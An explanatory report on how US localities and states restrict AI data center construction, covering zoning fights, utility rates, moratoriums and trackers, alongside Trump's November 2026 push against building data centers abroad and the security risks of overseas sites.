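# Local opposition to data centers in the United States and Trump's November 2026 push to keep AI construction at home

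## What an AI data center is and who decides where it is built

President Donald Trump wants American companies to build their AI data centers in the United States, but many American communities refuse to host them. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on companies that build them abroad, according to *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions had chosen to limit or ban data centers, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026). A president has little direct say in where a data center is built, because towns, counties and states hold most of that power.

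### What is inside, and how big it is

A data center is a warehouse full of computer servers. Wiseman (2026), of Penn State's Center for Energy Law and Policy, explains that it also holds cooling equipment, units that distribute power, and backup generators that typically burn diesel. Companies have used data centers for decades for photo storage, streaming and online shopping. AI data centers differ mainly in that their chips are packed more tightly. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes an Nvidia rack a little over two meters tall that holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in other data centers commonly draw around 10 kilowatts.

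Air cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips and then release the heat outdoors. They either evaporate water in a cooling tower, which uses a lot of water, or blow air over refrigeration coils, which saves water but generally takes more electricity. A town that bargains for low water use may therefore get a data center that needs more electricity.

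The share of electricity used for cooling varies by building. In data centers generally, about half the power runs the computing equipment and another 40% runs the cooling, according to *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service report. The big AI sites seem to be more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that their cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50% to the electricity the computers use. *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that semiconductors account for about 54% of spending. The building, with its cooling and power equipment, costs roughly $10 million per megawatt.

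Data center size is usually measured in megawatts (MW) because power is the hardest thing to get. Utilities and grid operators typically take several years longer to build new plants and lines than a developer takes to build a data center, so developers look for places with spare electricity. A site's size can be given as power capacity, which is what the whole campus can draw, or as IT capacity, which is the part that reaches the servers. Epoch AI estimates that actual use is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

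Wiseman estimates that one megawatt (MW) of continuous supply covers roughly 400 to 600 homes. The AI sites in Epoch AI's data range from under 50 MW, enough for a small city like Albany, New York, to more than 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt, or GW), enough for San Diego. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. All US data centers together used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024, and Lawson and colleagues cite a federal projection of 9.5 to 15.3% by 2030.

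The term "hyperscale" appears in many of the local fights but has no settled meaning. Lawson and colleagues use a low threshold of 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, while New York's 2026 order applies the term to projects needing more than 50 MW.

### How many there are

There is no government database of data centers, and private counts differ widely. Bragg reported about 4,000 operating in December 2025, with almost 3,000 more under construction or planned. Hatfield counted more than 3,000 operating and at least 1,500 in development as of February 2026. The newest count, Cleanview's *Data centers in the United States* (2026), listed 1,571 operating, 604 under construction and 3,064 planned on 5 December 2026.

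The totals shrink because the sources count differently, not because data centers closed. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counts buildings, while some directories count each rented room inside a shared building and include many small sites. Buildings are the better unit for disputes about local construction. The planned figure includes capacity that may open late. Lawson and colleagues cite a May 2026 analysis in which an investment bank expected only 50 to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

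About 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas, but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Pew Research Center (2026). As a result, some very small local governments have to decide on very large industrial projects. Plans also vary by state. In February, Georgia had 141 data centers planned and 94 operating, while New York, which has since paused large projects statewide, had six planned and 148 operating.

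### One project from farmland to construction

The developer Related Digital is building a 1.4 GW campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 2,277 people. At Wiseman's rate, that much power would supply 560,000 to 840,000 homes.

A developer first secures land, often through an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy at an agreed price within a set time. This is a private deal that needs no government approval. Local owners who planned to sell the Saline site, 575 acres of farmland, later joined the developer in court, according to The Livingston Post's *After initial rejection, Saline Township Board agrees to data center* (2025). Sometimes a government is the seller. Pima County, Arizona, sold a developer 290 acres for a project near Tucson for nearly $21 million, This Is Tucson reported.

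The local government then decides whether to rezone the land. On 10 September 2025, the Saline Township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the farmland. The township treasurer said that the project conflicted with the township's master plan and that emergency services were not ready for it. Related Digital sued two days later, according to Planet Detroit (2025), a local news outlet. The suit alleged "exclusionary zoning". In Michigan, a local government may not completely ban a lawful land use if suitable land exists and someone can show a need for that use, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). Saline Township had no industrial areas, which made it vulnerable to that claim.

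The refusal lasted five weeks. Attorneys had warned the township that it might face heavy damages, and on 15 October the two sides filed a consent judgment, a settlement that a court enters as its own order, allowing the project to go ahead. In return, Related Digital promised $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund, and agreed to a noise limit and a ban on using water for cooling. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, called the deal "the lesser of two evils" but thought other communities might have more room to resist. Nobody knows whether the township would have lost, since the case never reached a ruling.

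The state utility regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission, approved two special power contracts between the utility DTE Energy and the project in December 2025. The Michigan Attorney General (2025) objected that the commission had received more than 5,500 public comments but held no contested case hearing, a trial-like procedure in which outside parties can challenge the evidence. The power supply agreement in DTE's application runs about 19 years, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Its length matters because other customers could have to pay for the new grid equipment if the data center shuts before covering the cost.

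Arizona's utility regulator voted 4–1 in the same month to approve a power contract for the Tucson project. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) said its job was to check that the agreement met the rules and protected other customers, and one commissioner noted that the utility must serve everyone in its territory. A utility commission can approve power for a project that the neighbors oppose without ruling on whether it should be built there.

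States also handle most environmental permits, although federal law often sets the standard. Michigan's environment agency held a hearing on the Saline project's wetlands permit, where residents called the data center a threat to the Saline River, Planet Detroit reported. States frequently issue Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act permits under authority delegated by the federal government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). Federal agencies may have a direct role if a project includes a nuclear reactor, crosses federal land or needs a new interstate gas pipeline.

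Some cities can also influence a project by refusing to supply water, since most operators buy from municipal systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Water* notes. A refusal does not always stop the project. In August 2025 Tucson's city council refused to annex the Pima County site or supply it with water, but the developer switched to air cooling and continued with the project.

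Both the state and the township grant tax breaks. Michigan's legislature approved a sales and use tax exemption for data center equipment in late 2024 (Planet Detroit, 2025). The township could negotiate property tax within the terms of the settlement. Oracle requested a 50% abatement for 12 years on a project it now valued at $43 billion. *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026) put the value of that request at $147 million. The settlement obliged the township to grant an abatement, but the board based it on the settlement's $4.8 billion valuation, which cut the break to about a ninth of the request. The board also added a clause that lets taxing authorities reclaim the money if the project fails to meet certain conditions. The benefits of such breaks are disputed. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026) cites researchers who argue that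 state incentives exceed the revenue the centers bring in, and a Brookings Institution report that found fewer local jobs than many proponents claim.

The developer broke ground in June 2026, a month before the vote on the abatement, so the steps overlap. Local governments can also intervene after construction begins. In late November, Wayne County, Michigan, halted work at a Google site, according to Blitchok (2026), in *Oracle exec says tech industry mishandled Saline Township data center rollout*.

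### Who holds which power

According to Wiseman, local governments generally control whether and where a company may build, but states decide how far local zoning can reach. In "home rule" states, local governments have broad powers over land use. In "Dillon's Rule" states, they have roughly only the powers the state has granted, though many still write detailed zoning ordinances. West Virginia has gone furthest in limiting local control, blocking it for data centers that the state certifies as "high impact". The largest campus under construction in Cleanview's data, at 6,600 MW, is in West Virginia, though it is unclear whether the law drew it there.

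States also regulate electricity rates, the routes of new power lines and, in most cases, the location of power plants. A state can therefore stop a data center without changing the site's zoning, as New York's moratorium does by pausing state environmental permits. Regional grid operators, which cover much of the country, determine whether a large new user may connect to the high-voltage network. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees these operators, except in most of Texas, whose grid does not exchange power with neighboring states.

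That leaves the federal government with pollution standards, endangered species, nuclear licensing and the interstate grid. A September 2026 Congressional Research Service report, which Legis1 summarizes, found that Congress could regulate where data centers are built as part of interstate commerce and could override local limits (preemption). No court has directly addressed whether that power covers data centers. Until Congress acts, a president can speed up federal permits and pressure governors, but has no general authority to reverse a township's zoning vote.

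### Why American companies also build abroad

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet run data centers in other countries, and Oracle has built some, according to Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026). Google also plans a large project in Finland. Most of the usual reasons for building abroad are unrelated to the decisions of American town boards.

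The legal reason for building in more than one region is the hardest to get around. Data residency rules require companies to store or process some data in a particular country or region, and a site in Ohio can't satisfy a rule that data stay in Europe. Companies also build in several regions for reliability, so that they can keep a service running when one site fails.

Companies often cite response time as the reason to build data centers near users, but distance matters little for chatbots. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and around four times as long to reach Tokyo. A language model takes roughly ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so a user in Tokyo would hardly notice the extra delay. Delay matters more for self-driving cars and AI-driven video games. It matters least for training a model, because no user is waiting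 for a reply.

The Congressional Research Service warned in December 2025 that developers could take new projects to other countries if the US electricity supply fell short. But few countries have room for much of this load. Epoch AI expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. The upper figure is about 5% of American generating capacity, 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Single campuses are easier to place. A 3.3 GW campus, which is very large even by current standards, would need about 5% of the power in France and 9% in Britain.

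## How local objections became bans, 2025 to August 2026

In early 2025, opposition to data centers was centered in Virginia, which has more of them than any other state. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counted 142 opposition groups in 24 states, including 42 groups in Virginia, in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, which covers the period up to March 2025. By mid-2026 it had found 843 groups across every state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The early survey covered only 28 states, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but Fortune (2026) reported that the count more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, from 396 to 833.

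The opposition comes from both parties. Data Center Watch found that in districts where companies were considering large projects, 55% of the politicians who had publicly opposed them were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. This doesn't show that Republicans object more, because big projects tend to be in Republican states. Republican officials often objected to tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats focused on the environment.

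National polls also show a lot of resistance to nearby data centers. Nearly half of Americans opposed having one nearby in a late 2025 Ipsos survey, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion*. In 2026, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* put opposition to an AI data center in people's own community at 59%, and Fortune reported seven in ten. The polls worded their questions differently, so these numbers are only weak evidence that opposition grew. An earlier survey cited by Data Center Watch may be more informative because it asked about both data centers in general, which most respondents supported, and projects where they lived, which most viewed skeptically.

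### The objections and the industry's answers

Residents raise similar complaints from project to project. They expect higher electricity bills, heavy water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of open land. Many also resent how local governments and developers negotiate the deals.

Operators respond to concerns about water use by pointing to closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same liquid. Critics reply that even efficient systems can strain local supplies at the scale of a large AI campus, TechSpot reported. Saving water also usually takes more power, which can worsen complaints about electricity.

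Developers usually respond to objections about noise and appearance by moving their buildings farther from homes. In Henrico County, Virginia, the developer DC Blox withdrew a plan for up to 195,000 square feet after county staff and residents raised both concerns. In February 2025, it proposed a single-story building a third of that size, farther from homes and behind a self-storage facility. The new plan used a part of the same site that needed no rezoning, so opponents lost one of their best chances to stop it.

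Distance doesn't help much when people object to losing the land itself. In Culpeper County, Virginia, opponents of a 426-acre project worried about the rural landscape and a nearby battlefield park. Reusing an industrial site avoids this objection but doesn't always prevent opposition. In Janesville, Wisconsin, a plan to turn a former General Motors plant into a data center led to a proposed ballot measure that would add more hurdles, according to Krawczyk, in *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026*.

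Developers often ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. This secrecy is hard to defend in public, because residents may learn late who wants to build or what tax breaks are on offer. Developers have a commercial reason for it, since a landowner who knows that a large technology company wants a site can ask for more money. But the agreements leave residents less time to study a project, and some states have restricted them (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*).

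Operators say that a data center brings tax revenue and jobs, potentially including hundreds in construction, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy. But construction jobs end when the building opens, and a tax break reduces the revenue that was supposed to justify the project. In June 2026, Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey stopped accepting applications for the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. She said developers first had to show that they could build without raising costs for residents, according to Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts initiative would require local voter approval and other conditions*. The exemption required a data center to cost at least $50 million and maintain at least 100 jobs in the state.

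Technology companies also argue that blocking data centers gives ground to China in the AI race, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New York to impose country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). This may persuade a president or a member of Congress, but it does little to persuade a household that would hear the cooling fans, because that household would live with the noise and share the benefit with the whole country.

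### How a data center changes other people's electricity bills

A new data center can raise or lower its neighbors' electricity rates, depending mainly on how much new equipment the utility has to build and who pays for it.

State regulators generally let a utility collect enough to cover its approved costs, including a return on its investments. Fuel costs vary with electricity use, but the costs of power plants, lines and substations are mostly fixed, so the utility has to recover them however much it sells. The average fixed charge is the total fixed cost divided by the electricity sold.

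A hypothetical utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 20 million megawatt-hours a year, so it has to recover $50 of fixed costs on each megawatt-hour. A new data center then buys another 5 million megawatt-hours a year, about what an 800 MW campus would use running at 70% of capacity.

- If the utility has spare capacity and needs only $100 million a year in new equipment, it now spreads $1.1 billion over 25 million megawatt-hours. The charge falls to $44.
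- If it has to build a power plant and long transmission lines for $400 million a year, it spreads $1.4 billion over the same sales. The charge rises to $56.
- If it builds all of that and the data center never opens, the $1.4 billion falls on the original 20 million megawatt-hours. The charge rises to $70, assuming the regulator lets the utility recover the full amount.

The break-even point is $250 million a year, the new sales multiplied by the old $50 charge. Below that, the data center helps pay for the existing grid, while above it existing customers help pay for the data center.

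The last case is a worry because nobody knows how many of the planned data centers companies will build. Krawczyk notes that customers could end up paying for power plants and lines that aren't needed. In New York, requests to connect to the grid had reached nearly 12 GW by May 2026, including more than 8 GW added in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A utility may build too much if it plans for the whole queue, but waiting could leave it without enough capacity.

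Some states have responded with large-load tariffs, which are special rates and conditions that make big users pay for the grid equipment they need. In the example, a data center that covered its own $400 million would leave everyone else's charge at $50, and any contribution beyond that would lower it. Long contracts also help because they keep the company paying if its plans change. Utilities size the grid for the hours of highest use, so a data center that can cut its consumption in those hours needs less new equipment.

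A tariff on grid costs doesn't protect customers from higher wholesale prices, though. In a competitive power market, the operator generally calls on the cheapest plants first, and the most expensive plant it needs sets the price for all of them. If a data center uses up the cheap supply, the operator has to call on a more expensive plant, and every utility buying in that market pays more. Prices can stay high for years because new power plants take longer to build than data centers.

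Fortune reported studies that estimated data centers would raise wholesale power costs by 6 to 29% by 2030. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover local wires and other costs. If wholesale power made up half the bill, the increase would be about 3 to 15%. The wholesale estimates leave out the fixed costs of the local grid, which could raise or lower the total. The argument that data centers lower rates holds when a utility has spare capacity or the data center pays its full costs, but residents can't assume that either is true of a particular project.

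A company can supply its own electricity, which reduces demand on the market. But projects with their own power plants often attract more opposition, especially if the plants burn natural gas.

In July 2026, New Jersey Governor Mikie Sherrill signed laws that create a separate rate-setting process for data centers and require new state approvals for some transmission projects, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from campaigners who wanted New York to act as well. The laws also end a bonus that utilities received on their returns for belonging to the regional grid. In Texas, which is usually friendly to business, Governor Greg Abbott went further for a time by ordering a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit, Data Center Watch reported.

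### How communities refuse a data center

Moratoriums became popular partly because a local government can adopt one before anyone proposes a project. On 30 June 2026, Santa Fe County, New Mexico, paused new data center construction for 18 months, enough time for officials to write the planned land-use rules and environmental standards. Independence County, Arkansas, cited limits on the local water supply when it adopted a moratorium in August, even though no company had proposed a specific project. That moratorium runs through 2031, and a pause of more than five years is hard to distinguish from a ban.

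A county that writes its rules before anyone applies can decide where a data center may go, and may find it easier to defend a later refusal. Saline Township, Michigan, was vulnerable in court partly because its zoning left no land for industry.

Local governments can also deny the zoning or land-use change that a project needs. Near Port St. Lucie, Florida, a developer proposed Project Jarvis, a 1 GW data center worth up to $13.5 billion, on old farmland. The developer promised to build its own water facilities and to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers wouldn't see them. The project still lost a key planning board vote in October 2025. The developer withdrew in February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed regulating AI, according to Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026). The local vote may have been only part of the reason.

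A city council can approve a project after a planning board votes against it. Fort Worth's zoning commission narrowly voted against a $750 million campus in July 2024, and the city council approved the zoning two months later. A town can make its refusal firmer by removing data centers from its permitted zoning uses. Peculiar, Missouri, moved to do this in October 2024, blocking a $1.5 billion proposal. Developers can still sue, and TechRadar reported that some had begun to win.

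In April 2026, about 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, backed a measure that requires city leaders to get voter approval before they give tax breaks to data centers and other large projects. The measure doesn't prohibit construction, and a company willing to pay full taxes could avoid the vote. It also came too late to affect the $15 billion OpenAI and Oracle campus that had prompted it. Port Washington is in a county that has voted Republican for more than 20 years.

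In the same week, residents of Festus, Missouri, voted out every incumbent on their city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center, Krawczyk reported. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, had already recalled two port officials over a $100 million project in June 2023, and the new board canceled it a month later. An election can come too late to undo an approval, but it still warns officials elsewhere. It is unclear how seriously they should take that warning, because Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections. In the same week in April as the Festus vote, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of an Indianapolis council member who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing data centers.

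Opponents in Ohio tried to bypass local governments and the legislature. On 16 March 2026 the group Conserve Ohio filed a constitutional amendment to ban new data centers that need more than 25 MW, which would rule out most large AI sites. Ohio has nearly 200 data centers, the sixth-largest concentration in the country. To reach the November ballot, the group needed 413,488 valid signatures by 1 July, according to MultiState. Even if it had started collecting the day it filed, it would have needed almost 3,900 a day.

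Organizers must also collect signatures equal to at least 5% of the vote in the last election for governor in each of at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)*. On 22 June, nine days before the deadline, Conserve Ohio said it would aim for the 2027 ballot. Ohio lets petitions circulate indefinitely, so the group can keep collecting signatures.

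Local measures are much easier to get to a vote. Ballotpedia found that voters had decided four of them by 11 August 2026, and that a majority favored tighter limits each time. The November votes continued the pattern.

### Maine's veto and New York's moratorium

State legislators introduced more than 300 data center bills in the first six weeks of 2026, and legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. Few of the proposed moratoriums made much progress. A town that refuses a project gives up the revenue from one building, but a statewide moratorium may also stop projects that some towns want.

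In April, Maine's legislature passed LD 307, which would have paused new data centers above 20 MW for about 18 months, until November 2027, while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, agreed that a moratorium was "appropriate" given the effects of massive data centers in other states. But she vetoed the bill after lawmakers refused to add the exemption she wanted for a project in the town of Jay.

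Jay, a town of fewer than 5,000 people, lost its paper mill in 2023, along with hundreds of jobs and more than $1 million in tax revenue. A developer planned to put a data center on the mill site. Local authorities approved the plan unanimously, and nobody spoke for or against it at the vote, MultiState reported. Two of the most common objections were much weaker in Jay because the site was already industrial and the town badly needed the revenue.

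The legislature failed to override the veto. Maine did end its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). South Dakota also considered a moratorium but settled on a law that stops the state from limiting local governments' power to regulate or ban data centers, which is nearly the opposite of West Virginia's approach.

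New York's legislature passed its own bill on 4 June to freeze permits for 12 months, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat running for reelection, did not sign the bill, which her office called complex and in need of more work. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62, which took effect at once and made New York the first state with a moratorium. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, as quoted by King (2026), in *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, argued that local governments should be free to make their own deals.

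The order applies to new or expanded data centers that can use 50 MW or more. It pauses discretionary permits from the state's Department of Environmental Conservation, unless the department had already judged the application complete. It exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, including those of the state's Empire AI consortium. It also exempts quantum computing and biomedical research facilities, according to MeriTalk.

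The order has no fixed end date, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) pointed out, although many reports described the pause as lasting up to a year. It lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental study, which Hochul expects to take about a year. The study must cover energy, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and there will be a public hearing. Meanwhile, the department is to consider ways to make data centers pay more of their costs, including upfront payments for grid equipment and an insurance pool.

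The order is also narrower than some headlines suggested. Local governments can still issue their own permits, a project with a completed state application can continue, and a 49 MW data center is not covered. Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) nevertheless reported that no large data centers could be built in the state during the pause. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) put the value of the halted projects at $10 billion, less than the value of Project Jarvis alone. This fits New York's modest role in the AI buildout, since the largest data centers had mostly gone elsewhere.

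The legislature's bill, S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly, would go much further than the order. Its one-year moratorium starts at 20 MW, some of its renewable energy and labor rules start at 5 MW, and it defines a data center as anything with a peak demand of 1 MW or more. It also requires new electricity and water rates, public hearings on individual projects, and payments by large data centers to their host communities. Unlike the order, it exempts projects already under construction when it takes effect. DLA Piper notes that under the order, only the status of the state application matters.

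Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, listed the bill among those still waiting for the governor on 2 September. Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, reported that it was still making its way to her desk on 3 December. New York therefore had a moratorium but lacked most of the permanent rules its legislators had voted for.

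### How much construction was stopped

The totals depend heavily on what each tracker counts. Data Center Watch calls a project "blocked" if local authorities deny it a permit or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It calls a project "delayed" if opposition or regulatory trouble disrupts the schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

Both definitions are broad. The largest blocked project in the group's early report was a plan by the developer Tract in Arizona, which made up $14 billion of the $18 billion total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 but announced a similar project nearby that August. Data Center Watch counts a new proposal at a different site as a separate project, so the first stayed on the blocked list. A $3 billion project in Virginia stayed on the delayed list after the county approved it, partly because it still needed a substation and power lines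 that opponents could fight.

Heatmap, a climate and energy publication, keeps a narrower count of only the projects canceled after local pushback, which it finds through press accounts, public records and company announcements. It counted two in 2023 and six in 2024, before a sharp rise in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. A third tracker, Relae, also counts projects that community pushback stopped, according to McLaren (2026) in *Data center cancellations double*. Data Center Watch's 2025 total comes from a May article in Fortune (2026).

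| Tracker | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion | Fortune |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| Heatmap | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Not given (4.7 GW) | Gizmodo |
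| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion (3.5 GW) | Heatmap |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion | McLaren |

The projects that Heatmap counted as canceled in the first quarter of 2026 were worth about a third of Data Center Watch's total. The methods differ, but this suggests that much of the larger figure consists of projects that developers hadn't given up. The second quarter was quieter, though the 45 affected projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. Relae counted 16 projects, more than double its count for the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally denied seven and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

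In *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*, the market research firm Industrial Info Resources said it was tracking 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, that were due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. The projects that Data Center Watch listed for the first half of 2026 were worth about $198 billion, or roughly 7% of that. This compares six months of opposition with five years of plans, so the share could grow considerably, though it could also shrink as delayed projects go ahead. Construction was still under way in December, when Cleanview listed 604 data centers being built.

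Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* cites Heatmap data showing that residents or activists were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers in January 2026, and that about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition are canceled. If all 99 faced sustained opposition, developers would cancel about 40, or 5% of all planned data centers.

Opposition is also only one cause of delay. Hiar's *Data center construction delays grow* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the 140 data centers due to open in 2026 to be late, citing power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community resistance. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no sign of construction in February, although a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming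 delays on opposition alone. A company with no power connection may use a hostile public meeting as a reason to withdraw, and it's impossible to tell from the counts which problem mattered more.

The effect on sites that companies never propose is harder to measure, because developers that avoid hostile counties don't appear in these totals. John McWilliams, who heads data center research at the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, said in June that pushback was slowing the market and leading some developers to reconsider where they build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* (2026).

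## American data centers abroad and Google's Finland plan, 2025 to September 2026

A developer that loses an American site can look for a more welcoming one in another county or abroad. Until autumn 2026, the Trump administration didn't treat foreign data centers as a loss to the United States. It had a program to help American companies sell AI systems abroad, and Trump announced some of the largest foreign projects himself. In September 2026, however, he publicly objected to Google's plan to invest about €13 billion in Finland.

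### The program to export American AI

On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead of China. It called for faster data center permits at home and for exports of the full "American AI stack" to allies and partners, meaning everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The plan argued that if American companies didn't meet other countries' demand for AI systems, those countries would turn to America's rivals.

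The same day, Trump signed an executive order giving the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose packages for particular countries or regions, and the government would support the ones it chose with diplomacy and financing such as loans and guarantees. Each package had to include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications.

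Exports don't necessarily reduce construction at home, because a foreign government that wants its own AI data center may not want to rent one in the United States. But foreign and domestic projects compete for the same chips and electrical equipment.

### The Gulf projects

Trump's biggest foreign deals came two months before the export program. In May 2025, he announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build data centers for frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

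The largest project is a campus that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of 5 GW, more than three times that of the Saline Township project in Michigan. G42 partnered with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank on a 1 GW section called Stargate UAE, and the partners expected its first 200 MW to open in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain announced plans with the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD for up to 500 MW each over five years.

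The White House said the Emirates had also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as the ones in the Emirates. Because of that promise, Trump could present the agreement as a gain for domestic construction.

Only a small part of this capacity had clear backing in the first months. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to each of G42 and Humain. Based on Epoch AI's power figure for a rack of Nvidia chips, 35,000 chips would draw about 50 MW before cooling, or 1% of the planned Abu Dhabi campus's capacity. Later licenses could raise that share. In August 2026, Brookings still described what the Gulf agreements could do "if realized".

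By then, the region had also become more dangerous for data centers. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. The strikes caused structural damage and cut the power, and water from the fire suppression systems did more damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

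### What the United States risks by building abroad

The Brookings paper is the first in a nine-month project on the security of overseas data centers, and it mostly sets out questions for later papers. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, which is a possible conflict of interest because Google builds data centers abroad. However, the paper discusses the risks much more than the benefits.

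The argument against building abroad starts with the value concentrated in a frontier data center, which holds specialized chips, private software, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Someone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders as possible thieves, and warns that they could also sabotage a site or secretly manipulate its systems.

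Training models at home and using foreign sites only to answer questions wouldn't remove this risk, because the servers that answer questions also need the weights. A company could keep its newest models in the United States and run older ones abroad, which would limit what a thief could take but give foreign customers a worse product.

Spies and insiders can also reach data centers in Virginia, so the argument holds only if foreign sites are easier to break into. That seems likely in some countries and doubtful in others. Brookings hasn't yet estimated the difference but plans to assess the likelihood of different threats in later papers.

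Foreign legal control is a more certain risk, because a data center always falls under the law of the country it stands in. The host government may be able to force a company to hand over data or change how it operates, and physical security doesn't protect against a lawful demand. This applies even to close allies, whose intelligence and data laws don't always match American interests.

Brookings also worries that a country hosting a large share of American AI capacity could use it as leverage in a dispute, because data centers are expensive and can't be moved. The paper compares this to the concentration of advanced chipmaking in Taiwan, though it doesn't expect AI data centers to become that concentrated. The United States has leverage too, since a host that relies on American companies for replacement chips and new models has a reason not to seize the data center. Which side has the advantage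 probably depends on how much capacity the United States has elsewhere.

Physical attack is the risk with the clearest recent evidence, after the strikes in March. Operators can reinforce buildings, put them underground or install defenses against drones, but these measures are costly and may fail against repeated attacks by cheap drones. An attacker can hit the power supply instead. An agreement with the host government can't guarantee the site's safety when the threat comes from a third country.

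### What it gains

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, was a prominent defender of the Gulf agreements. He argued in 2025 that turning the Gulf states away would push them toward China, whereas if they built with American technology, their companies and governments would come to rely on it and American firms would earn the revenue.

Sacks also thought that critics exaggerated the danger of smuggling. An AI server rack is about eight feet tall and weighs two tons, so an inspector can visit a data center and count the racks. Counting works well for detecting missing racks, but less well for detecting missing chips, and Brookings notes that some of Nvidia's data center chips are portable enough to smuggle. It doesn't detect the theft of model weights, because a thief can copy the files without removing anything.

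Building abroad can also give American companies more electricity and money. Brookings points to cheap energy, permissive rules on where to build, and Gulf state funds that invest in AI developers. These advantages matter more if slow grid connections and local opposition limit construction at home. But the paper reports that the United States is among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to a new site.

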